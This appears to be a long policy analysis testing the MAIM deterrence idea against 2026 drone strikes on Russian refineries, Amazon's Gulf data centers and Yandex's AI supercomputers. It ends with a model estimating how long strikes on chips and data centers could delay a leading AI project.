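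The damage to state revenue is harder to measure. Russia can still sell the crude it can't refine, and in late April its seaborne crude exports were about 500,000 barrels a day above the 2023–2025 average. The state also paid oil companies about 1.03 trillion rubles between April and June, mostly to hold down fuel prices at home. Partsvania warns against blaming the strikes for all of that, because the payments also depend on world prices and the exchange rate. By August, crude production was also down 940,000 barrels a day from its January peak, according to The Straits Times' *IEA further cuts Russian oil output forecasts on Ukrainian attacks* (2026).

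The strikes have not made Russia scale down the war. Stratfor's *Assessing the Impact of Ukrainian Strikes on Russia's Oil Sector* (2026) predicted in May that they would drain money from oil companies without changing Moscow's calculations. In July, RANE's *Ukrainian Strikes Deepen Russia's Fuel Refining Crisis* (2026) said they were unlikely to reduce the Russian war effort in the short term. Both forecasts have been correct so far, and in November Russia was increasing its own drone and missile attacks.

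President Trump announced a truce on energy targets on October 11, just after agreeing to let Russia export diesel to the United States, and pressed Ukraine to stop striking refineries. Zelensky said he would stop only if Russia stopped attacking Ukraine's energy system. Russia kept attacking, though the Kremlin apparently wanted Ukraine's strikes to end. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Drohnenangriffe legen ein Drittel der Raffineriekapazität lahm* reports that in November Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, complained that Ukraine was ignoring Trump's appeals.

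This failure to persuade matters less for MAIM than it might seem, because a saboteur who can keep a project from succeeding doesn't need to change the other government's mind. The October truce points to a different problem, which is that a campaign lasting months gives other countries time to object. Ukraine's most important partner did so when the strikes got in the way of a trade deal.

### From refineries to data centers

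National totals understate what drones can do to a single target. Ukraine was trying to wear down an industry of 35 major plants, whereas a saboteur might care about only one AI project. In RAND's data, the refinery at Tuapse, on the Black Sea, was closed from May 2026 into November, and two others had not recovered from attacks in September. The refinery campaign suggests that a state able to attack the same site repeatedly can keep it closed for months.

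A single successful attack causes a much shorter delay. Two nights of strikes disrupted the Volgograd refinery for eleven days. If a rival is several months ahead, a delay that short would not change who reaches superintelligence first. A delay of six to eight months might, but most refineries disrupted for that long had suffered repeated attacks or lost equipment that was hard to import.

Repair times for a damaged training cluster are much less clear. A complete rebuild should take under two years if parts are available, and partial repairs should take less. No owner has had to rebuild a giant AI campus after an attack, so models of delays to AI projects have to assume a repair time.

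Spare capacity probably helps AI developers less than it helped Russia. Chips are expensive and go out of date quickly, so a company in a race has little reason to leave a fifth of them idle. But it could sacrifice less important uses, as Russia did with its exports. A developer that uses many chips to serve customers could switch some of them to training. This works only if enough of the chips are in one place, whereas a Russian refinery could make up for the lost output of another refinery hundreds of kilometers away.

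Access to replacement parts could matter more than the size of the explosion. Sanctions extended refinery repairs in Russia from weeks to months, and a developer that cannot buy the best chips would face similar delays after an attack. A developer with friendly suppliers would recover much faster, though it might have to wait behind other customers or pay for their place. A state that wanted the damage to last would therefore have good reason to also put pressure on the chip supply chain.

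The greatest difference is political. Ukraine could return to Slavyansk four times in a year because it was already at war with Russia and had little to lose by attacking again. It also had the industry to supply repeated attacks. The company that makes the drones used against Moscow was building about 100 a day in June 2026, and only about 10 percent reached their targets. A state at peace that struck a rival's data center would have to decide after the first attack whether to continue, while the rival repaired the site, reinforced its defenses and considered how to retaliate.

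Distance makes this harder still. Ukraine could repeat its refinery strikes because it launched long-range drones from its own territory. A drone attack on the large American data centers would have to be more like Operation Spiderweb, and an operation that depends on surprise is much harder to repeat.

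## What happened when Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers?

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon Web Services (AWS) first estimated that it would need at least a day to restore power. In September it told customers that it could not restore access to some of their data at all.

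The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, considers the attack the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Iran was already at war and had the targets within range of its own territory, two of the advantages that Ukraine had against Russian refineries.

### Three damaged sites

The drones arrived before sunrise on a Sunday. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary by Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), identifies them as Shaheds. In Bahrain, no drone hit the site. RUSI attributes the damage there to debris from a nearby strike, while AWS said only that a drone had struck close by.

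Two of the three availability zones in the UAE region went offline, as did one in the Bahrain region. AWS designs its regions to survive the loss of a single zone, so the UAE region could not run normally on its remaining zone.

In a statement quoted by Chan (2026) in *Iran's revenge*, AWS said in general terms that the strikes had damaged buildings and interrupted the power supply, and that water used to fight fires had caused further damage in some places.

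Many people in the Gulf noticed the outage through their phones. The ride-hailing and delivery company Careem reported disruptions, as did the payments firms Hubpay and Alaan, the data company Snowflake and several of the largest Emirati banks. AWS may not have caused all of the banks' problems. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) described intermittent problems with mobile apps and phone banking, but said the cause was still unclear. Reuters later reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the AWS outages had affected some banking operations.

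Chan called the effects of the drone strikes localized and limited, unlike those of earlier software failures at AWS, which had knocked out services around the world.

### From one day to more than six months

Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS told customers in early March to expect a "prolonged" recovery because of the physical damage. AWS also advised them to move their work to other regions. Most customers in Bahrain had done so by the time a second zone there failed in April, which made the whole region unavailable.

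On April 30, AWS said recovery in the UAE would take several more months. Its status page listed 37 services there as disrupted, and the company had suspended billing in the region, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

On September 15, AWS said it could not restore access to anything that customers had kept only in one of its three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two, so all three had been affected by then, although only two went offline on March 1. In Bahrain, it had exhausted every option for recovering what customers had not moved out in time. The damage there exceeded what its services "are designed to withstand," the company said in an update quoted by Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). AWS promised more news about the UAE in the coming months and about Bahrain in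 early 2027.

Most UAE customers had already restarted elsewhere from backups or from data they could still copy, so only customers without a usable copy in another place lost data permanently. An AI developer could likewise protect itself by storing copies of its model in another country. In an attack, it would then lose chips and time but not the model.

AWS's disruption lasted more than six months, far longer than the eleven days for which drones disrupted the Volgograd refinery in 2025, but the difficulty of repairing data centers is probably not the only reason. Fighting continued on and off, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz delayed construction supplies across the Gulf. AWS could also serve its customers from other regions, so it had less reason to rush people and equipment back into a war zone than a developer racing a rival would have.

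Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles later struck the Bahrain site and that Iranian state media claimed it was destroyed. A cruise missile carries a much larger warhead than a Shahed, so part of the loss may not be evidence of what drones can do, which is another reason Bahrain is the weaker example.

### Iran's motives

*Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Iran's Fars News Agency openly stated on Telegram that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to find out what part such centers played in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. The statement was vaguer than some news reports, which took it to mean that the site hosted American military computing. It also concerned the only one of the three sites that no drone hit directly.

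The American military uses AWS for several purposes, including running Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence work. It is not public whether any of this work ran in the Gulf. AWS declined to comment on Iran's claim. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said the government keeps its sensitive work in US-only facilities, but that the strikes might have affected contractors' data.

Jarnecki and Sylvia think it "highly likely" that Iran hit the UAE sites on purpose. Iranian strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise, and a data center is a large target for a Shahed. After the attack, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of AWS, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. Later in March the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) named 17 American companies and G42, an Emirati AI firm, according to UA.News'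 *Iran warns of possible attacks on regional data centers and cables*.

The lists are better evidence of Iran's policy after the strikes than of what it intended on March 1. Iran might have found it useful to claim a plan even if it had hit a data center by accident or because a local commander decided to. But the two direct hits on the same morning are harder to explain as accidents.

RUSI suggests three motives, which may all have played a part:

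- Iran wanted to impose costs. The Gulf states have sold themselves to foreign investors as safe places, and American technology companies matter a great deal to the US stock market.
- It wanted to learn something about military use of the sites, or at least to send a message to companies that work with the American military. Jarnecki and Sylvia think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites did any military computing, so it could not have counted on a military gain.
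- It wanted to disrupt daily life and make the war feel close.

None of these motives involved stopping the development of advanced AI. Iran was punishing states and companies it saw as helping its enemies, whereas MAIM relies mainly on denial.

The uncertainty about military use also matters legally. The laws of war protect a commercial data center that serves civilians. If it also does military work, it can be a lawful target, but only if the expected military benefit outweighs the harm to civilians. An attacker can rarely see from outside who is using the computers. A state that wanted to sabotage an AI project would have a similar problem if the same campus also served hospitals and banks.

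### Investment after the attack

Construction on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued after the strikes, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). But insurance costs have risen sharply. Tahir Gok, a consultant on data centers in the region, told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about committing new money.

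The largest known change is to the UAE–US AI Campus, a 5-gigawatt project led by G42 that was supposed to fill a single 26-square-kilometer site in Abu Dhabi. At full capacity, it could draw power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, published in The Straits Times, reported that six people familiar with the project told Reuters in September that the government was revising the plan because of the war. Four of them said the campus would now probably become a network of data centers across the country. The government is also considering air defenses and underground buildings.

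The revision was not final, and Reuters could not establish how it would affect the cost or the schedule. G42 said work was progressing as planned. The first phase, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, is staying where it is, with some added protection. G42's data center division expected the first 200 megawatts to be ready in the last quarter of 2026. If Reuters' sources are right, up to 4 gigawatts would move elsewhere, but no capacity would be cancelled.

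*Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026), in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times, instead presents the revision as a defeat for the UAE and its American partners. The article relies on the same Reuters report, which describes the project as changing rather than ending.

OpenAI's position is less clear. The company was supposed to take 1 gigawatt, or 20 percent of the campus, but The Wall Street Journal reported in September that it had not signed a lease. The partners announced the campus in May 2025, so OpenAI had already gone about nine months without a lease when the war began, though the war may still have made it hesitate. OpenAI told Reuters that it was making good progress in the UAE. UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a partnership that OpenAI announced on November 2 with G42 and the state oil company ADNOC. That deal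 is about using OpenAI's models to run an oil business, so it doesn't settle whether OpenAI will rent the computing capacity.

Other companies have kept investing in the Gulf. In September Microsoft announced that it would invest more than $10 billion in technology there by 2030, though only $2 billion of this was new. Oracle added data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia during the war, according to The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026). An Oracle executive said the company was reluctant to disclose all of their locations, and that customers were postponing routine purchases but continuing with strategic ones.

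In July, the American government also published a rule that lets G42 and its cloud company Core42 buy advanced American chips without an export license until April 6, 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). The Gulf's AI industry depends on American chips, so the rule may affect its growth more than the loss of a few cloud sites.

Current construction is a poor test of whether the attacks frightened investors, because companies agreed to most of it before the war and would lose money by leaving. If investors do retreat, unannounced projects should be affected first. The war might not be the cause of such a retreat, since Gok thinks investors are also waiting to see whether Gulf data centers can find enough customers.

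### Iran's threats since March

Iran has continued to threaten data centers. In April its armed forces released a video presenting Stargate UAE as a potential target. In October Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said on state television that Iran could destroy data centers, AI facilities and communications cables across the region if the war resumed, according to Shafaq News' *Iran’s undersea cable threat raises risks for Iraq*. Later that month the speaker of parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, warned governments and funds not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that helped Iran's enemies.

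Rezaei told CNN that attacks on American-built data centers in the Gulf could cause an economic crisis worse than the crash of 1929. Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* notes that he offered no evidence and that the United States is expected to have about half of the global data center market by 2030. According to Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*, about six analysts consulted by CNN expected broad and sustained attacks to seriously harm the Gulf economies but do little harm to the American economy.

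Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute in Washington thinks the threats are meant to prevent another American attack. In The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes*, he says Iran wants Gulf governments and company executives to fear for their investments and put pressure on President Trump. On this reading, Iran is using data centers for deterrence by punishment.

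This makes Iran's threat the closest real case so far to what MAIM proposes at the top of its escalation ladder. The threat also meets MIRI's two conditions for deterrence fairly well. The red line is clear, because Iran says it will strike if the war resumes, and the threat is credible, because Iran has already hit data centers. A state that threatened a rival's AI project in peacetime would have no such record. Crossings of its red line would also be much harder to observe than an air raid, because they would depend on what researchers were doing with their computers.

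It is unclear whether the threat is working. Trump has said he held off on further strikes because Gulf allies asked him to, The New Arab reports in *US says thwarted Iranian drone attack on Bahrain*. That is the kind of pressure Vatanka describes. But Gulf governments also worry about their cities, ports and oil fields, and Trump's remark, as reported, did not mention data centers. The United States has also kept up its naval blockade of Iran.

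### Cloud sites and AI projects

The attack is strong evidence that states other than great powers can put commercial data centers out of service. Iran was under heavy attack itself, and its targets belonged to the world's largest cloud company and were in countries that host American forces. Iran used a type of drone that several states can now mass-produce.

The strikes are much weaker evidence of what drones could do to AI projects. The damaged sites were commercial cloud facilities, not frontier training clusters, and no AI project is known to have stopped because of their loss. Customers who moved to another AWS region needed only a small part of its capacity. A developer that lost a training cluster could not move its work so easily. The same drones might therefore have done far more harm to an AI developer than they did to Amazon, but Iran has not tested this. It has so far only threatened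 Stargate UAE, the Gulf project most like a frontier site.

The harm Iran suffered for the attacks is also hard to measure, because it was already at war with the United States and being bombed by American forces before the first drone reached an Amazon site. Nothing that happened in the Gulf suggests that a country at peace would risk such a war to delay a rival's AI.

The UAE's response may be the most useful evidence for judging MAIM. After data centers burned on its soil and Iran named its main AI project as a target, the government decided to continue the project. If Reuters' sources are right, it is now working to make the project harder to destroy. The UAE mainly wants to diversify an oil economy, and a government that believed it was close to superintelligence would have a stronger motive to keep going.

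## What happened when Russia and Ukraine struck each other's data centers?

Russia began attacking Ukrainian data centers on September 23, 2026, and 15 days later Ukrainian drones hit a Russian one. Within four days the drones had shut two of the five main data centers of Yandex, an internet company often called Russia's Google, and knocked out part of a third. Yandex's cloud business was running normally again by November 19. Two of the three Yandex sites also housed computers for training AI models, unlike the Amazon sites in the Gulf, which were ordinary cloud facilities, so the Yandex strikes are probably the closest any country has come to the kind of attack described in MAIM.

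### The strikes from September to December

Most of the Russian strikes fell on Kyiv. The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Yandex Data Center After Wave of Russian Attacks* (2026) reported that at least eight major data centers had been hit there by October 8. Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company's supercomputers* (2026) reported at least eight companies whose data centers Russia had damaged or destroyed, some of them more than once. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because a company can own several data centers or rent space in a shared one.

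Eight is also a minimum. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* names five of the companies. The Russian outlet CNews, in *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026), lists eight others, which would bring the total to 13. But CNews relies largely on Russian military statements, and its list includes an office of the mobile operator Kyivstar.

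Independent reporting confirms that Russia hit data centers, but only Moscow has given a military reason for the strikes. Russia's defense ministry said that a Kyiv data center belonging to the telecom company DataGroup processed and transmitted intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Hits DataGroup Data Center in Kiev Providing Ukraine Intel* (2026). TechRadar's *Russian bot traffic decimated overnight after Ukraine drone strikes* (2026) reported that one strike in Kyiv killed four people and cut off 100,000 households from the internet.

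Ukraine responded on the night of October 7–8, when drones started a fire at a Yandex data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow. The data center occupies part of a machine-tool factory, so it wasn't clear at first which one Ukraine had meant to hit. Strikes on Yandex sites in Kaluga and Vladimir over the next three days made it much less likely that the data center had been hit by accident.

On October 14, drones hit a data center belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, in the Saratov region. A senior Sberbank representative said the attack had not affected the bank's operations, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that the site was still under construction, so the claim is plausible.

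Four days later, drones hit a site in the Leningrad region belonging to VK, which runs Russia's largest social network, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026) also reports a strike on a Federal Tax Service facility. The Yandex, Sberbank and VK sites account for five of the six regions, so the tax service's site was presumably in the sixth, Nizhny Novgorod.

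| Date in 2026 | Site | Reported damage | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 23 to October 8 | Data centers of at least eight Ukrainian companies, mostly in Kyiv | damaged or destroyed | Meduza, The Moscow Times |
| October 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | whole site shut | Yandex |
| October 9 | Yandex, Kaluga | several modules disabled | Yandex |
| October 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | whole site shut | Yandex |
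| October 11 | Ukrainian data centers | unknown | Russia's defense ministry only |
| October 14 | Sberbank, Saratov region | no effect on operations | Sberbank |
| October 18 | VK, Leningrad region | unclear | Vedomosti |
| October | Federal Tax Service | unclear | TechRadar |
| December 2 | Data center in Dnipro | unknown | Russia's defense ministry only |

The ministry said the Dnipro site gave Ukrainian forces fast internet for processing intelligence and satellite images. CNews had no other source and could not say whether the site was repairable.

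### Outages and recovery

Yandex divides its cloud into availability zones, as Amazon does, and Sasovo housed one of them. The whole zone went down on October 8, along with the websites of Russian Railways and several regional governments and news outlets. Yandex's search engine and taxi service kept working. A source who knows Yandex's systems told the Russian outlet The Bell that the company could cope with losing one data center, would have serious problems after losing two, and might not be able to keep its core services running after losing three. UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* reported the remark.

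According to UA.News' *Three Data Centers in One Week* (2026), more than 80 Yandex Cloud services had problems after the third strike, including the interface other companies use to access Yandex's language model, YandexGPT. Taxi orders, food deliveries and the payment service Yandex Pay also failed. The pizza chain Dodo could not take orders even inside its restaurants, and users reported outages in Kazakhstan, Serbia, Belarus and Armenia.

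The strikes probably did not reduce the activity of Russian bots on social media, although President Zelensky suggested that they had and the claim was widely repeated. Automated traffic from Yandex's networks did collapse, but most of it probably came from programs that collect web pages for the company's search engine. Cloudflare, which monitors internet traffic, found that bot traffic had moved to other hosts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services*.

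The claim also matters for whether the strikes were lawful. Kubo Mačák, an expert on the laws of war, said that hosting bots or propaganda accounts is not enough to make a data center a military target. Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI thinks the strikes probably broke international humanitarian law.

Yandex restored some important services by October 12 and the key services of its cloud by October 23. It opened a new cloud zone within 13 days. In a letter to customers reported by Kommersant, it dated the disruption from October 8 to November 18, a period of six weeks. It charged cloud customers nothing for October.

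On November 10 Yandex said that customers could again access 97.16 percent of their cloud data and that the other 2.84 percent was permanently lost. The equipment that held the lost data was too badly damaged, and the customers affected had not made backups on the platform. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен*. Yandex now turns on backups by default for new virtual machines. By December 2 users had access to 99.99 percent of their files on Yandex Disk, the company's consumer storage service.

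Yandex took six weeks to bring a service back, partly on new sites. Some of Amazon's services in the Gulf were still down after six months, but much of that delay concerns the damaged zones themselves, so the two times are not directly comparable. Yandex has announced the recovery of its services, but not that the buildings in Sasovo and Vladimir are back in use.

The financial damage is still uncertain. At the end of October Yandex withdrew its 2026 forecast of about 20 percent revenue growth and adjusted earnings of 350 billion rubles, or about $4 billion. But it said it did not plan to raise capital spending, because it had already paid for reserve capacity and equipment, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» потерял в прибыли из-за увлечений ИИ и музыкой* (2026). If so, either the strikes destroyed less equipment than the outages suggested, or Yandex had an unusually large reserve.

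### Were the supercomputers damaged?

Yandex had three supercomputers for training AI models, all small clusters of Nvidia A100 chips. Chervonenkis, with 1,592 chips, and Lyapunov, with 1,096, were in Sasovo, according to Mynavi News' *ロシア大手ITサービス「Yandex」のデータセンター2拠点がドローン攻撃で損傷* (2026). Galushkin, with 1,088, was in Vladimir. In the Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers, Chervonenkis fell from 19th in November 2021 to 101st in June 2026, Lyapunov from 40th to 161st, and Galushkin from 36th to 134th.

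For more than two weeks, Yandex would not say whether the machines had survived. Tom's Hardware thought they probably had not, because the fire at Sasovo was so large. The independent Russian outlet T-invariant reported that all three machines were out of service. It estimated that cleaning the servers could take up to half a year and replacing damaged chips would take years, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026).

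The American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL published satellite images of Vladimir that showed hits on five of the site's nine buildings. Centrum.cz's *Ukrajinské drony smetly superpočítač Galuškin* reported that a former head of Yandex's Ukrainian business told RFE/RL the company had lost at least half of its compute.

On October 26 Yandex contradicted these accounts. According to Kommersant, the company said that none of the three supercomputers was damaged, that it had already moved them to new sites, and that they would soon be training language models again. CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА* (2026) noted that Yandex gave no date for restarting them.

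No independent inspection has confirmed Yandex's statement. The company had good reason to play down its losses, because its shares fell after the first strikes and its customers were deciding whether to stay. But it also made the embarrassing admission that some customers' data was permanently lost, and it would struggle to hide the loss of three supercomputers for long.

The outside estimates are not strong evidence against the company. Satellite images show which buildings drones hit, but not what happened to the racks inside. The former executive may have been right about how much compute was unavailable that week, since with two sites closed and a third damaged, half of Yandex's computers could have been idle without being destroyed. T-invariant's forecast of a delay lasting years depends on heavy damage to the chips, which nobody has shown.

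Even if Yandex is right, the strikes interrupted the use of its supercomputers. Sasovo closed on October 8 and the machines had not restarted by October 26, so two of them were out of use for at least 18 days and Galushkin for at least 15. The outages probably lasted longer, since moving and reconnecting thousands of chips takes time.

Some training may have continued on other machines. In September the head of Yandex's AI assistant, Valery Stromov, described a system that uses servers to answer users' requests during the day and trains models on the idle ones at night. But after the strikes, Yandex needed its remaining servers to restore services for millions of people, so it would have had fewer to spare for training.

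None of this made much difference to the leading AI developers. The three machines have 3,776 A100 chips in total. Colossus 2 has about 390 times their processing capacity, even if each A100 is counted as equal to the newer, faster H100. Sberbank says Russian developers are six to nine months behind American and Chinese ones, while a university close to the Kremlin puts the gap at up to three to five years. On either estimate, Russia is too far behind for damage to Yandex's computers to change who reaches superintelligence first.

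### Replacing chips under sanctions

If the strikes destroyed any of the chips, Yandex would have trouble replacing them. The United States restricts exports of the A100 and newer Nvidia chips to Russia, so the company cannot legally order replacements from Nvidia or its ordinary dealers. Smugglers can supply some at a high price. Before the attacks, sanctions had kept Yandex from upgrading the machines, which is partly why the machines fell so far down the Top500 list.

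A supercomputing expert who spoke to T-invariant thought the worldwide shortage of chips and other components was an even bigger obstacle than sanctions, according to Geekweek's *Ukraińskie drony uderzyły w Yandex. Trzy komputery nie działają*. The two problems make each other worse, because when chips are scarce, manufacturers can sell everything they make to lawful customers, and buyers who depend on smugglers have to outbid them. The shortage affects more than AI chips, and cyber policy researcher Oleg Shakirov notes that Russia has to import most data center equipment.

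An American developer would face the same worldwide shortage, but it could order directly from Nvidia, and its government would want it to succeed. Chinese developers are in between, because American export controls also limit what they can buy, but Huawei and others design AI chips in China. Tom's Hardware expects that Yandex would have to train future models on Chinese infrastructure if it lost its own machines.

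A strike that destroys chips would therefore set Russia back longer than it would the United States or China. This is a problem for MAIM because the countries most likely to reach superintelligence are better able to replace destroyed chips.

### Russia's search for spare capacity

Yandex arranged for other cloud providers to take in some of its customers, but Russian providers had little spare capacity. Industry sources told Kommersant that nearly 90 percent of the country's cloud resources were already in use. Moscow had only about 50 MW of unused data center capacity. The Kaluga site alone can draw up to 49 MW, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* (2026), so replacing the whole site would have taken nearly all of Moscow's unused capacity.

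President Vladimir Putin has ordered private data centers to set aside 10 percent of their capacity for Russian information services that the government may need to keep running. Operators get ten days to make the capacity available. They can keep using it until a government subcommission calls for it, and then they have 24 hours to hand it over.

The decree adds no capacity. If 90 percent of cloud resources are in use, a 10 percent reserve would take up about all that is left, and an operator that is already full would have to move paying customers out within a day. The decree does change who loses service after an attack, since the tax office and the railways could keep running while private companies go without. An AI developer could be in either group, depending on whether the government counts its models as an essential service.

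Businesses have started looking for backup capacity in Kazakhstan and Belarus. Yandex has also changed its user agreement so that it is not liable for failures caused by drone attacks.

### Did the reprisals restrain either side?

On October 8 Zelensky came close to claiming the Sasovo strike. "We always respond in mirror-like fashion," he said, adding that Russia had been hitting Ukrainian data centers and that he couldn't share all the details, according to Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. The arms manufacturer Firepoint announced that Ukraine had used the company's one-way attack drones at Kaluga, as IBC World News' *Ukraine Strikes Yandex Data Centre in Russia* reported.

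If this was meant as deterrence by punishment, Russia had good reason to stop, because an exchange of strikes on data centers should hurt it more than Ukraine. Much of Ukraine's digital infrastructure runs on Amazon's cloud, and Ukraine can move services to data centers in other countries. Russia has pushed its citizens toward domestic services, many of which depend on a handful of Yandex data centers.

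Russia did not stop striking Ukrainian data centers. On October 11, the day that drones closed the Vladimir site, its defense ministry announced new strikes on them, according to Sputnik's *Russian Forces Hit Data Centers Used by Ukraine's Military* (2026). On December 2 it announced the strike in Dnipro. The ministry is the only source for these attacks, but even if it exaggerated them, the announcements suggest that Russia did not want to end the exchange, because a government that did would have little reason to advertise new attacks.

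The Russian strikes may have become less frequent. Russia hit at least eight companies in the first 15 days. The earlier strikes that CNews lists all date from September and early October, and apart from the October 11 announcement there is then a gap until December. The attacks on Yandex are one possible explanation, but there are others. Russia may already have hit the sites it cared about most, and Ukraine was moving some of its digital infrastructure underground. CNews also gives examples rather than a full count, so it may have left out attacks in between. Russia was not holding back in general, since it increased its drone and missile attacks on Ukraine in November.

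Threats of punishment did not deter Ukraine either. It attacked Yandex in response to Russia's September strikes, and its drones hit the Sberbank and VK sites after Russia's October 11 announcement.

Still, this is a weak test of what a threat could do in peacetime, when a state has much more to lose. Russia and Ukraine had been fighting for more than four years, and each was already trying to hurt the other in many ways. By November, Ukraine was attacking refineries almost every day, so the loss of a few data centers added relatively little to the damage Russia was suffering. Ending the strikes on data centers would not have brought Russia peace, or even an end to the attacks on its refineries.

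The war also makes threats look more credible than they would be in peacetime. Ukraine needed little resolve to send drones to Sasovo when it was sending hundreds elsewhere in Russia. A government at peace might well not retaliate if a rival struck its data centers.

The speed of Ukraine's reply may be more relevant to MAIM. Ukraine took 15 days to hit a data center in return, using weapons it already had. Even if a saboteur aims only at denial, the victim can respond with punishment. A state considering a strike on a rival's training cluster therefore has to consider how many of its own data centers it is prepared to lose.

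## How long could strikes delay a leading AI project?

A very large attack on a country's data centers and chip suppliers might delay its leading AI project by one to five years, according to a 2026 model of such strikes. If the attack came in the last year before superintelligence, the delay would be no more than three years. The attacker would have to hit several dozen such sites, many more than Iran, Russia or Ukraine is known to have hit so far.

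No country has tried to delay a leading AI project with strikes, so any estimate depends on assumptions about how fast the victim could replace its chips and how much losing them would slow its AI research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, lists as open questions how effective sabotage would be and how long it takes to make AI chips or build a data center.

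### The strike model

The model forecasts how AI would develop without an attack, then removes some of the computing power and measures how much later the same milestones arrive. Each milestone, such as a superhuman AI researcher or superintelligence, corresponds to an amount of effective compute, which is processing capacity adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. If a better algorithm halves the processing needed for a given result, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

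The forecast has two main parts:

- **Compute.** The world's total grows according to a forecast by the researcher Romeo Dean. Epoch AI's data show how the chips are spread over sites. China starts with about 14 percent of the world's compute, and the author lowers this to 9 percent by the time of the strike, on the assumption that the United States will have partly cut off legal imports, smuggling and remote access to foreign data centers.
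- **Software.** Algorithms improve according to a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Researchers with more compute can run more experiments and find better algorithms sooner, so destroying chips slows software progress too.

The author then tries out attacks of three sizes.

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect on the leading project |
|---|---|---|
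| Minimal | Either the largest data centers or the chip supply chain | Very little delay from hitting data centers, even with 90% of compute gone; a peak delay nearly ten times as long from hitting the supply chain, but only if the attack comes early |
| Medium | Data centers and the supply chain together, once | A peak delay not much longer, but the attack stays effective for longer |
| Maximal | Data centers and the supply chain, then 90% of all new compute every month | The longest delay, for as long as the attacker can keep going |

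An attack on chip production works best early, before most of the chips the project will need have been made. But at that stage a government would have little evidence that a rival was close to superintelligence, and so little reason to risk a war. By the time the evidence is strong, the rival will already have installed most of the chips.

The estimate of several dozen sites is also conservative. It counts a campus as one target even if it has many buildings.

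### How fast new chips make up the loss

Destroying 90 percent of a country's compute could have little effect, because total compute grows so quickly that today's stock is soon only a small part of it.

As an illustration, suppose a country's compute doubles every 12 months and a strike destroys 90 percent of it. If the country had 1 unit of compute before the strike, it would have had 2^(t/12) units after t months without the strike.

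If the strike doesn't affect later deliveries, the country has 2^(t/12) − 0.9 times its pre-strike stock after t months. It returns to its pre-strike level when 2^(t/12) equals 1.9, which takes 12 × log2(1.9), or about 11 months.

Growth could instead depend on the chips that survive, for example if a company buys new chips with revenue from its existing ones. If a tenth of the country's chips survive and that stock doubles every 12 months, the country has 0.1 × 2^(t/12) of its original stock after t months. It returns to its old level after 12 × log2(10), or about 40 months.

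The difference is even larger for a project that needs more compute than the country had when it was attacked. Suppose it needs four times as much, which the country would have reached in 24 months without a strike. With deliveries on schedule, the country gets there in 27.5 months, a delay of only 3.5 months. If growth depends on the surviving chips, the delay is still 40 months, because the country has a tenth of the planned amount at every date.

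The delay also depends on how fast compute grows. Compute at the largest site that Epoch AI tracks has doubled about every six to seven months since August 2024, although a country's total may grow more slowly. The table shows the effect of the same 90 percent loss at different growth rates.

| Compute doubles every | Return to the old level, deliveries on schedule | Delay to a milestone at four times the old level, deliveries on schedule | Delay to any milestone, growth dependent on surviving chips |
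|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.6 months | 1.8 months | 20 months |
| 12 months | 11 months | 3.5 months | 40 months |
| 24 months | 22 months | 7 months | 80 months |

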